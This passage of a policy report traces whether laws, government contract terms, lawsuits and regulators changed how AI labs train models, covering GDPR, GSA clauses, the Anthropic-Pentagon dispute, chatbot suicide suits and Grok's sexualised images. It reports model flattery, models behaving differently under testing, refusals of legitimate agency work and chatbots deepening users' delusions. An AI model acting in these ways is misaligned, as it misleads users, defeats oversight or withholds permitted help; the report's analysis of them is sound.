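In the second year of the law, European firms stored about 23% less data and did about 14% less computing, relative to American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts before the law. These percentages are converted from logarithmic estimates, which would give 25.7% and 15.4% if read directly as percentages.

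Several checks support the GDPR as the cause. Storage in the two regions followed similar trends before May 2018, and the gap opened afterwards. It doubled between the first year and the second, so a study that stopped after a few months would have missed most of the effect. Cloud prices did not diverge. The results were similar for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which seldom have their own servers, so firms probably didn't just move their data elsewhere. Computing fell too, which suggests firms did more than delete files they never used.

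The decline is relative to American firms, so European firms may still have stored more data each year, but with slower growth. Demirer and colleagues could not see what kind of data the firms held. They also excluded firms that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, as a frontier lab probably would. The study therefore shows that a law can change how much data ordinary companies keep, but it provides no evidence about AI training.

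The two laws create different incentives, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Under the GDPR, every extra store of personal data brings security costs, requests for deletion and liability if it leaks. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by about 22%, so keeping less of it saves money. New York's law requires employers to publish a document about their tools, and an employer can reduce its risk by publishing nothing. When a rule makes the targeted practice itself more expensive, changing that practice is more likely to be the cheapest adequate response.

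### A checklist for AI labs

Nobody publishes records of a frontier lab's cloud spending that show what each training run was for, so outsiders have to look for other signs that the lab has changed its practice. Each of these signs can mislead.

| Sign | Example under the dosing rule | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that cost the company something | The lab delays a release by a month to retrain the model | The lab may have had another reason for the delay, or may exaggerate the cost |
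| A dated change in data or training | A training log records that the team removed dosage tables in May | The team may have removed them because they were badly formatted, and the log is usually the lab's own |
| A measured change in model behaviour | Outside testers find that the new model declines to name doses that the old one gave | A filter can produce the same refusals, and some models behave differently when tested |
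| A difference between jurisdictions | The model declines in the country with the rule and answers elsewhere | A filter based on location would do this, while a lab that retrains one model for the whole world would show no difference |
| Staff with power to stop a release | The medical safety officer can block a model that names doses, and has done so | Executives may overrule the officer, or the officer may never use the power |

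A difference between jurisdictions is the most useful sign of what caused a change, because few other causes stop at a border. But it is weak evidence that training changed, as the New York employer showed when it switched off its tools for local jobs. A dated training log can establish that the data changed without showing why. A researcher who found both would have a much stronger case than one who found two differences between jurisdictions.

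It is hard to judge from outside whether someone has the power to stop a release. If the medical safety officer has never blocked a model, the officer may have no real power, or developers may be fixing their models before the officer sees them because they expect a refusal. Records of models that failed an internal test and went back for more training would help to distinguish the two, but labs rarely publish them.

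### When paperwork binds later

Supporters of disclosure rules argue, with good reason, that a document can bind a company later even if publishing it changes nothing at first, because courts, regulators and employees can hold the company to it.

New York's experience partly supports them. Employers had reason to fear a published audit because somebody could use it against them. The city's enforcement department has since promised to look for breaches more actively, according to AI Audits USA, and DLA Piper has warned employers that their risk is growing. California's fines for breaking a published safety framework rest on the same idea. Rules and policies also help employees in internal arguments. Deng and colleagues report that staff often cite current or expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for their work.

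Edelman's research is a reason for caution, because a court may accept the paperwork as proof that the company took care. The document then protects the company instead of constraining it. Whether a document constrains a lab depends largely on its wording and on who can check compliance. A promise to "take medical safety seriously" is too vague to break. If a lab promises not to release any model that names a dose in more than 1% of test conversations, a violation is possible, but only someone who sees the test results will know about it.

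Public scrutiny alone may not be enough. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found just 15 discussions on Hugging Face in which users alleged a breach of the AI Act. One user started ten of them, and other people reported that user as a spammer in three of those ten.

A new policy therefore gives a researcher something to check later, but it isn't evidence of a changed training decision when it comes out. The researcher should save a dated copy, note any promise specific enough to break, and compare it with what the lab does at its next release. Labs sometimes revise their safety frameworks, so the promise may have changed by then. If it hasn't, and the lab sends a model back for more training because it failed the 1% test, the policy is part of how the rule reached a training decision.

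## Government purchasing terms on model behaviour and use

A government that buys AI models can write requirements into the contract, test the model and stop paying if the model fails. Since 2025, US agencies have tried to use contracts to get certain behaviour from models, such as politically neutral answers, and to get permission to use models for any lawful purpose, including purposes the developer has ruled out. A lab may have to retrain a model to change how it answers political questions, but it can grant permission by editing the contract.

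### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

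Under that exception, a lab that instructed its model to favour one side of a debate could arguably satisfy the order just by publishing the instruction. The word "intentionally" also narrows the duty. If a model picked up a slant from its pre-training data and nobody at the lab intended it, the lab may not have broken the second principle, though a false answer could still break the first.

The order left the details to the White House budget office. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to ask every language model vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary such as a system card, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that breach the principles. Large developers usually produce the first three anyway.

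An agency that wants more assurance can ask which steps in pre-training and post-training affect the accuracy of the model's answers. It can also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. A vendor can meet all these requests by describing what it already does. Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

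Under the memo, M-26-04, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. But the memo exempts national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. A lab would be unwise to plan a pre-training run around a rule that may lapse soon after the model comes out. The expiry date matters less for post-training, which is cheaper.

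### Three wordings of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use. In 2026, it published three versions of a clause on AI, and each treated training differently.

| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles; diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | A flat duty to follow the principles; no dogma named | Most references to the principles removed |
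| Training | No retraining required to stop refusals | No partisan judgments introduced through training data or fine-tuning | Reasonable efforts to train the model to answer factually |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. It barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A vendor could therefore have complied by removing a filter, rewriting a system prompt or waiving a term of use. If the model still refused because of its post-training, the vendor would apparently not have been in breach.

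The June draft limited the licence to the work described in each contract, but its neutrality terms extended to how labs train their models. The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments "through methods such as training data selection, fine-tuning", retrieved documents or system prompts. GSA had also dropped the words "commercial efforts", which made neutrality the one area where the June draft was stricter than the earlier one, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

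A ban of this kind is difficult to trace because a lab that never meant to slant its data can comply by changing nothing, which leaves no evidence. It is also difficult for a lab to be sure it has complied, because choosing training data always involves judgment. A team might exclude a partisan website because the writing is poor, and an official might see the exclusion as political. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft.

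GSA then replaced the ban with a duty. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The wording now includes "train", so the clause does reach a training decision. But every lab already tries to make its models accurate for all its customers, so fewer factual errors in the next generation of models would not by themselves show that the clause had an effect.

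The clause covers agency purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, so the wording could change again. M-26-04 still requires agencies to put both of the order's principles into their contracts, so political neutrality remains a condition of federal business even though GSA's clause hardly mentions it.

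### Tests, change notices and termination costs

The October clause also lets the government run automated tests for bias, falsehoods, safety problems and "unsolicited ideological content" on a model it has bought. Officials can therefore still measure neutrality, even though they have removed most of the duty to provide it. The tests apply to the product as agencies use it, including its filters and system prompt, unlike the tests that government institutes run before a model's release.

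In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to use its own benchmarks and keep them secret. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to use widely available methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". The objection is reasonable, since a vendor can't fix a fault it hasn't been told about. But a secret test is more likely than a published one to affect training, because it is harder to game. A lab that knew the questions could write a filter or a line in the system prompt for each one, but without them it has to improve the model's behaviour across the whole subject, most naturally in post-training.

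Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less capable or truthful. These notices would be valuable to researchers because each would tie a change in behaviour to a date. They cover only changes for the worse, though, so a lab that retrained its model to be more neutral would not have to report it.

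The March and June drafts also required contractors to tell the government whether they had modified a model to comply with foreign rules, which could help trace how policy affects training. A lab that changed its training because of the EU AI Act would have had to disclose this to an American official on a known date. BSA asked GSA to drop the requirement or limit it to models specially modified at a foreign government's request. The public may never see any disclosures agencies collect, because the March draft promised to keep vendors' confidential documents confidential.

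If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke it, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. The March draft set no limit on this cost for breaches of the neutrality principles. The October clause caps it at 25% of the value of the affected order. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some critics of the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

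### Did the order make models more neutral?

Labs were training models to be politically neutral well before the order. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, already made an objective point of view the default. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, describes reinforcement learning that rewards the model for showing character traits, including some related to political even-handedness. Anthropic dates this training to early 2024. The claim that the order led these two labs to begin training for neutrality therefore gets "no path".

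They could still have trained harder for neutrality because of the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, reports a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It measures five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side of a dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

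OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 15 days after Trump signed the order, and would have done most of the post-training before the signing. This makes the order a poor explanation for the improvement, though it doesn't quite exclude an effect, because OpenAI may have expected such a rule from the new administration.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 100 were political, it could be up to 1%.

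Anthropic instead gave each model 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same task from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grader model then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which therefore graded its own answers, although it did not get the highest score.

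These scores describe models at one moment, so they can't show a trend. They also combine the effects of training and system prompts, both of which Anthropic uses to discourage Claude from volunteering political opinions.

M-26-04 came out four weeks after Anthropic's report. Vought listed bias tests that use "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" among the evidence that agencies may request. Anthropic's paired test came before the memo, so it was not a response to it. The July order could have encouraged both labs to publish their results, but so could years of complaints from users and journalists, or a wish to sell to people of all political views. The claim that the order led labs to train later models harder for neutrality is rated "possible".

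In May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, a study in which about 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The raters saw most models as leaning left on most questions, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted, so a vendor worried about a federal test might not need to retrain its model.

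Those ratings predate the order, so they provide only the first half of a before-and-after comparison. To complete it, researchers would need to ask newer models the same questions, without their system prompts, and include a comparison group, much as the GDPR study used American firms. Chinese models that American agencies don't buy could serve as that group.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

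The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's security agency knew of these limits when it cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

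That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, making the demand on Anthropic a standard purchasing term.

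Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February, Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

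Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). Anthropic and the Pentagon still kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

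Two days later, GSA published its first draft clause, which included a licence for any lawful purpose and a ban on refusals based on vendor policy. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of the dispute. The draft's terms closely resemble those at issue in the dispute, but it is dated February 2026, so GSA may have written it before the talks collapsed.

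### Two courts, two answers

According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had exceeded the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Government lawyers had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

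In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation of Anthropic while it heard the case. On 25 September, it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

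On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues from three earlier cases that the court will probably agree to do so. The case was still open in November 2026.

The two courts also gave different accounts of why the Pentagon acted. In their April order, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Washington judges named Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the impetus. Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment, because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years and raised no supply chain concern until the argument became public. She treated this timing as evidence of motive. Her explanation fits the timing better, but the refusal was still a necessary cause.

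### What the dispute changed

The Pentagon's demand affected terms of use by leading Anthropic to offer to give up most of its restrictions. The emails between the two sides are direct evidence of the bargaining.

The claim that the Pentagon's ultimatum changed how Anthropic trained Claude before the talks collapsed is rated "no path". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the military usage policy as a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technically. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or switch off a model after delivery. Removing the two prohibitions would have changed what the Pentagon had promised but not the model's weights, and Anthropic refused to remove them.

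Government demand had already influenced training. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. When Anthropic announced the models publicly in June 2025, it said it had built them using feedback from government customers and that they refused less often when handling classified material. Claude Gov also has different safeguards. A monitor scores the risk of each prompt, but it can't block an answer and Anthropic can't see the scores.

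An episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) illustrates the difference. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Public health staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, for example, but such questions call for caution in a commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court record doesn't show whether this involved new training, a different filter or a switch to another model.

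The claim that government demand led Anthropic to train models that refuse less is "supported". Ordinary customers can't buy Claude Gov, which makes commercial demand an unlikely cause. The evidence is weakest on the training itself, because outsiders have only the company's description of how these models differ. No published contract term appears to have required these models. Anthropic seems to have built them because a customer wanted them and no simpler change would have been enough.

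The Pentagon's lawyers eventually argued that, whatever a contract allowed, Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a model before delivering it. Lin found no evidence that it would, and noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. But the lawyers were right that permission terms have a limit, because post-training can lead a model to decline some lawful uses that the contract allows. A buyer that wants the model to carry out those uses has to specify that behaviour and test for it.

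### How much federal money matters

Federal contracts make up a small part of the largest labs' income. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that the company reported in February 2026. Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025, OpenAI offered them ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year.

The tracing procedure's cost condition suggests how far such sums can influence training. Suppose a lab risks losing a $100 million order and paying removal costs at the maximum of 25% of the order's value, for a total loss of $125 million. If the lab puts the chance of this at 5%, its expected loss is $6.25 million. An extra round of post-training at a net cost of $20 million would be worthwhile only if the chance were at least 16%. A new system prompt costs so little that it would be worthwhile even if the chance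 were very small.

*GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was moving from a flat fee to a discount based on usage. If agencies pay for each token, a lab's federal revenue will grow with the number of tasks they give its models, and the lab will lose more revenue if they stop using them.

The supply chain designation threatened Anthropic much more than losing the contract did. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because companies that sell to the government might stop using Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

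If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, even a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100 million, five times the cost of that extra round of post-training. By this arithmetic, a lab that would ignore an ordinary purchasing term might well retrain a model to avoid being blacklisted. Anthropic could have avoided the threat by signing a document, which would have required almost no engineering work, but it refused. It told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Other labs that watched the dispute may have become more accommodating as a result, but any effect on their training is only "possible".

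### Should buyers set such terms?

Any customer may decide what to buy, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor. There is also a democratic argument, since elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the military acts. Hegseth objected to giving a vendor "veto power" over the Pentagon, and a commander would understandably not want to discover a supplier's policy during an operation. Lawfare's early analysis found serious legal problems with the designation but acknowledged that Claude did raise concerns about vendor reliability. The CDC's trouble with refusals is a mild example of this problem.

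Terms about behaviour have a further advantage over many regulations, because the buyer can test whether the model meets them. A vendor whose model fails a federal test can lose the order, whereas New York's employers could comply with the hiring law by publishing an audit, whatever its results.

The case against requiring neutrality is stronger than the case against requiring accuracy. The officials who decide what counts as an "ideological dogma" are partisan, and the March draft named one that the administration opposed. Labs also tend to train one general model for most of their customers. If a lab changed its post-training to satisfy a federal test, the public would get the changed answers too, though no legislature had voted on them. A separate government model or system prompt would avoid this, but the purchasing term would then be irrelevant to everyone else.

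Penalties that reach beyond the contract are harder to defend. A government that stops buying Claude is acting as a customer, but one that forbids its suppliers to do any business with Anthropic is using a power no ordinary customer has. CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A company that can't predict which disagreement will make it lose its other customers may give way on matters no contract mentions, including how it trains its models, and such concessions would be almost impossible to trace.

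The buyer may also know less about the product than the vendor does. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare partly because it believed Claude would make mistakes with grave consequences. The Pentagon could obtain the right to use a model this way from another company, or in a later version of the same contract, but permission would not make the model more reliable.

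## Lawsuits and penalties over harm to users

People harmed by a model can sue its developer, and in some places regulators can fine the developer. A court decides whether the company should have acted differently and what it owes, but usually leaves the company to work out how to avoid the next case. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over suicides that followed long conversations with the chatbots. In early 2026, regulators in several countries pursued xAI over sexual images that users made with its chatbot, Grok.

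### What a plaintiff has to prove

If a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the user could sue on several grounds, and each would push the lab towards a different kind of change.

In a negligence claim, the user has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The harm must also have been foreseeable, meaning that a sensible developer would have expected something like it. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

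B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. L includes the victims' losses, whereas a lab making its own calculation counts its fines and lost sales.

Suppose a model's wrong answers about doses cause ten poisonings a year, with an average loss of $3 million each. If a $20 million round of post-training would prevent them all, the lab would be negligent not to do it, because the expected loss is $30 million. But if a $1 million filter would prevent eight of the ten, the lab would be negligent not to add the filter. Once it had, it could reasonably decline to retrain, because it would be spending another $20 million to prevent only $6 million in losses.

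A design-defect claim can be stricter on the company, because the user has to prove that the design made the product unreasonably dangerous but not that the company was careless. In many American states, the user must also identify a safer design that the company could have used. For a chatbot, that might be a different training objective, a cleaner dataset or an extra test before release. The user's lawyers therefore have a reason to demand training records and hire experts who can read them.

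In a failure-to-warn claim, the user argues that the company should have disclosed the danger, and a notice under the chat window might be enough to prevent the next such claim. A design-defect claim argues that the product itself should have been safer, which gives the company a more direct reason to change training, though the safer design may be the same model with a better filter.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

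Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's argument that software cannot be subject to strict product liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

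It is unclear whether training counts as design or expression. A missing age check is plainly part of the design, and a character's reply is expression, but the training that made such a reply likely is arguably design. Garcia sued over both the lack of age checks and the data the model had learned from, and the judge did not have to decide at that stage which had caused the harm.

She also allowed the case against Google to continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, her order cited Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" in Character.AI's language model. If other courts agree, a lab that supplies a model could be liable for an app that another company builds with it. A supplier that doesn't control the app's filters would have to protect itself through its contracts or by changing the model.

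Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, groups the ruling with cases over social media addiction, in which courts also looked at how a product works. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

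Garcia's suit may still have led Character.AI to change a model. In December 2024, the company announced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic content. It said it had been developing the model for about a month, so Garcia's suit came early enough to explain it, unlike one that two more families filed in Texas three days before the announcement. A commercial motive is unlikely, because a second model costs money and probably makes the service less popular with teenagers. The claim that Garcia's suit led Character.AI to train a model differently for minors is "supported", although the only evidence of how the company made that model is its own description.

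In November 2025, Character.AI went further and barred minors from open-ended chats, an access restriction that required no model training. By then California had passed a law on companion chatbots and US senators had proposed banning them for minors, so the lawsuits were one of several likely causes.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the changes to ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine, the parents who sued OpenAI in August 2025, claim negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Their design claim extends to what OpenAI trained its model to do. In an amended complaint, they compare versions of OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour and argue that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to stay in them. There is a reasonable case for staying, since a flat refusal may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. OpenAI denies responsibility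 and says that ChatGPT urged their son more than 100 times to seek help.

| Date | Event | Layer the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | – |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a model for minors | Post-training, probably, and filters |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o | Post-training (return to an earlier version) |
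| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | – |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | – |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Interface and filters |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model | Post-training |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | Access |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins predicting users' ages in ChatGPT; Character.AI and Google agree to settle | Interface and filters |
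| May 2026 | OpenAI adds "safety summaries" to some conversations | Context given to the model |
| June to October 2026 | Nine states sue OpenAI | – |

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because of a training mistake. It had released the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. On 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version. It later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and trials with users had gone well. It promised to add such a test and to let problems of this kind block a launch, which would make flattery part of an evaluation gate.

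The Raines sued four months after the update was withdrawn, so the claim that their suit caused the withdrawal is rated "no path". The update also could not have contributed to their son's death, because he died two weeks before its release.

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model that autumn and deployed the new version on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and "taught the model" to recognise distress, calm a conversation and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its standard dropped by 65–80%.

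The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide.

The tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models did not yet answer ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A new model will usually do better on cases chosen this way, even if it has not improved much overall. OpenAI also decided what counted as a good answer. Still, a rise from 27% to 92% is hard to explain without some real change in the model.

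It is less clear that a lawsuit caused the change. OpenAI points out that the original GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August, already mentioned work on better benchmarks and stronger safeguards for distress. That was 19 days before the Raines sued, so the claim that their suit started the work is classed as "no path".

The suit could have sped up the work. But journalists were also reporting on users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and in September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from OpenAI and six other companies. OpenAI could also have been responding to the general risk of liability, since Garcia's case was ten months old by then. This report grades the claim that liability led OpenAI to retrain the model as "possible". Internal emails about the release date could raise that grade, if the lawsuits reveal any.

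Most of the other changes did not alter the model's weights. OpenAI planned to route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It had already trained those models to follow written safety guidelines, so routing applied that existing training to more conversations. Parents can restrict a child's account, and a setting described in OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* makes the product more cautious about subjects such as gore and sexual roleplay. The safety summaries carry warning signs from earlier in a conversation, or from past ones, into later answers. OpenAI tested responses with and without the summaries, which suggests that it can switch them off without retraining.

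The Raines' suit is a good explanation for the parental controls, which OpenAI promised a week after they filed and introduced within about a month. But those controls don't protect adults. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that missing safeguards let the chatbot deepen his delusions. To reduce the risk of suits like his, OpenAI needs changes that apply to every user, such as the October retraining.

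### The states' suits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five new private suits from the same week and note that California has combined many earlier private cases into one coordinated proceeding. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

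The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. A company can address that accusation by making fewer claims, without changing its models. Other allegations concern training decisions more directly. The states allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and that its models' flattery was part of an effort to make users dependent. Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If OpenAI settles, researchers should check whether the terms set requirements for testing or training, because a settlement can impose duties that no statute does.

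### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample.

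Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). Ofcom then opened a formal investigation, which could end in a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or began their own inquiries, according to a report carried by LexisNexis.

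X announced stronger measures on 14 January, a date confirmed by Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). In a statement quoted by DW, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

These measures all restrict access or output. The geographic block is good evidence that xAI was responding to the law, because it applies only where the images are illegal. But the claim that regulators led xAI to retrain its image model is only "possible", since the company announced no retraining.

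The restrictions did not work well. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that users could still undress people in existing images. Five months later, Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026. A developer breaks it by selling or launching a system that is meant to produce such material. A developer can also break it with a general-purpose system if two conditions hold:

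- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse.

This ban is one of the few rules that mention training in their operative text. But it describes training as a possible source of the danger and lets the developer choose the remedy. The preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, alongside filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse. It adds that the ban should not prevent developers from building the technical capability to generate images.

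A company that runs its model on its own servers can therefore probably comply by using filters, if they work. The filters have to account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, so filters that let through as much as Grok's did in January would presumably not be enough. If a company's filters kept failing, refusal training could become the cheapest way to comply.

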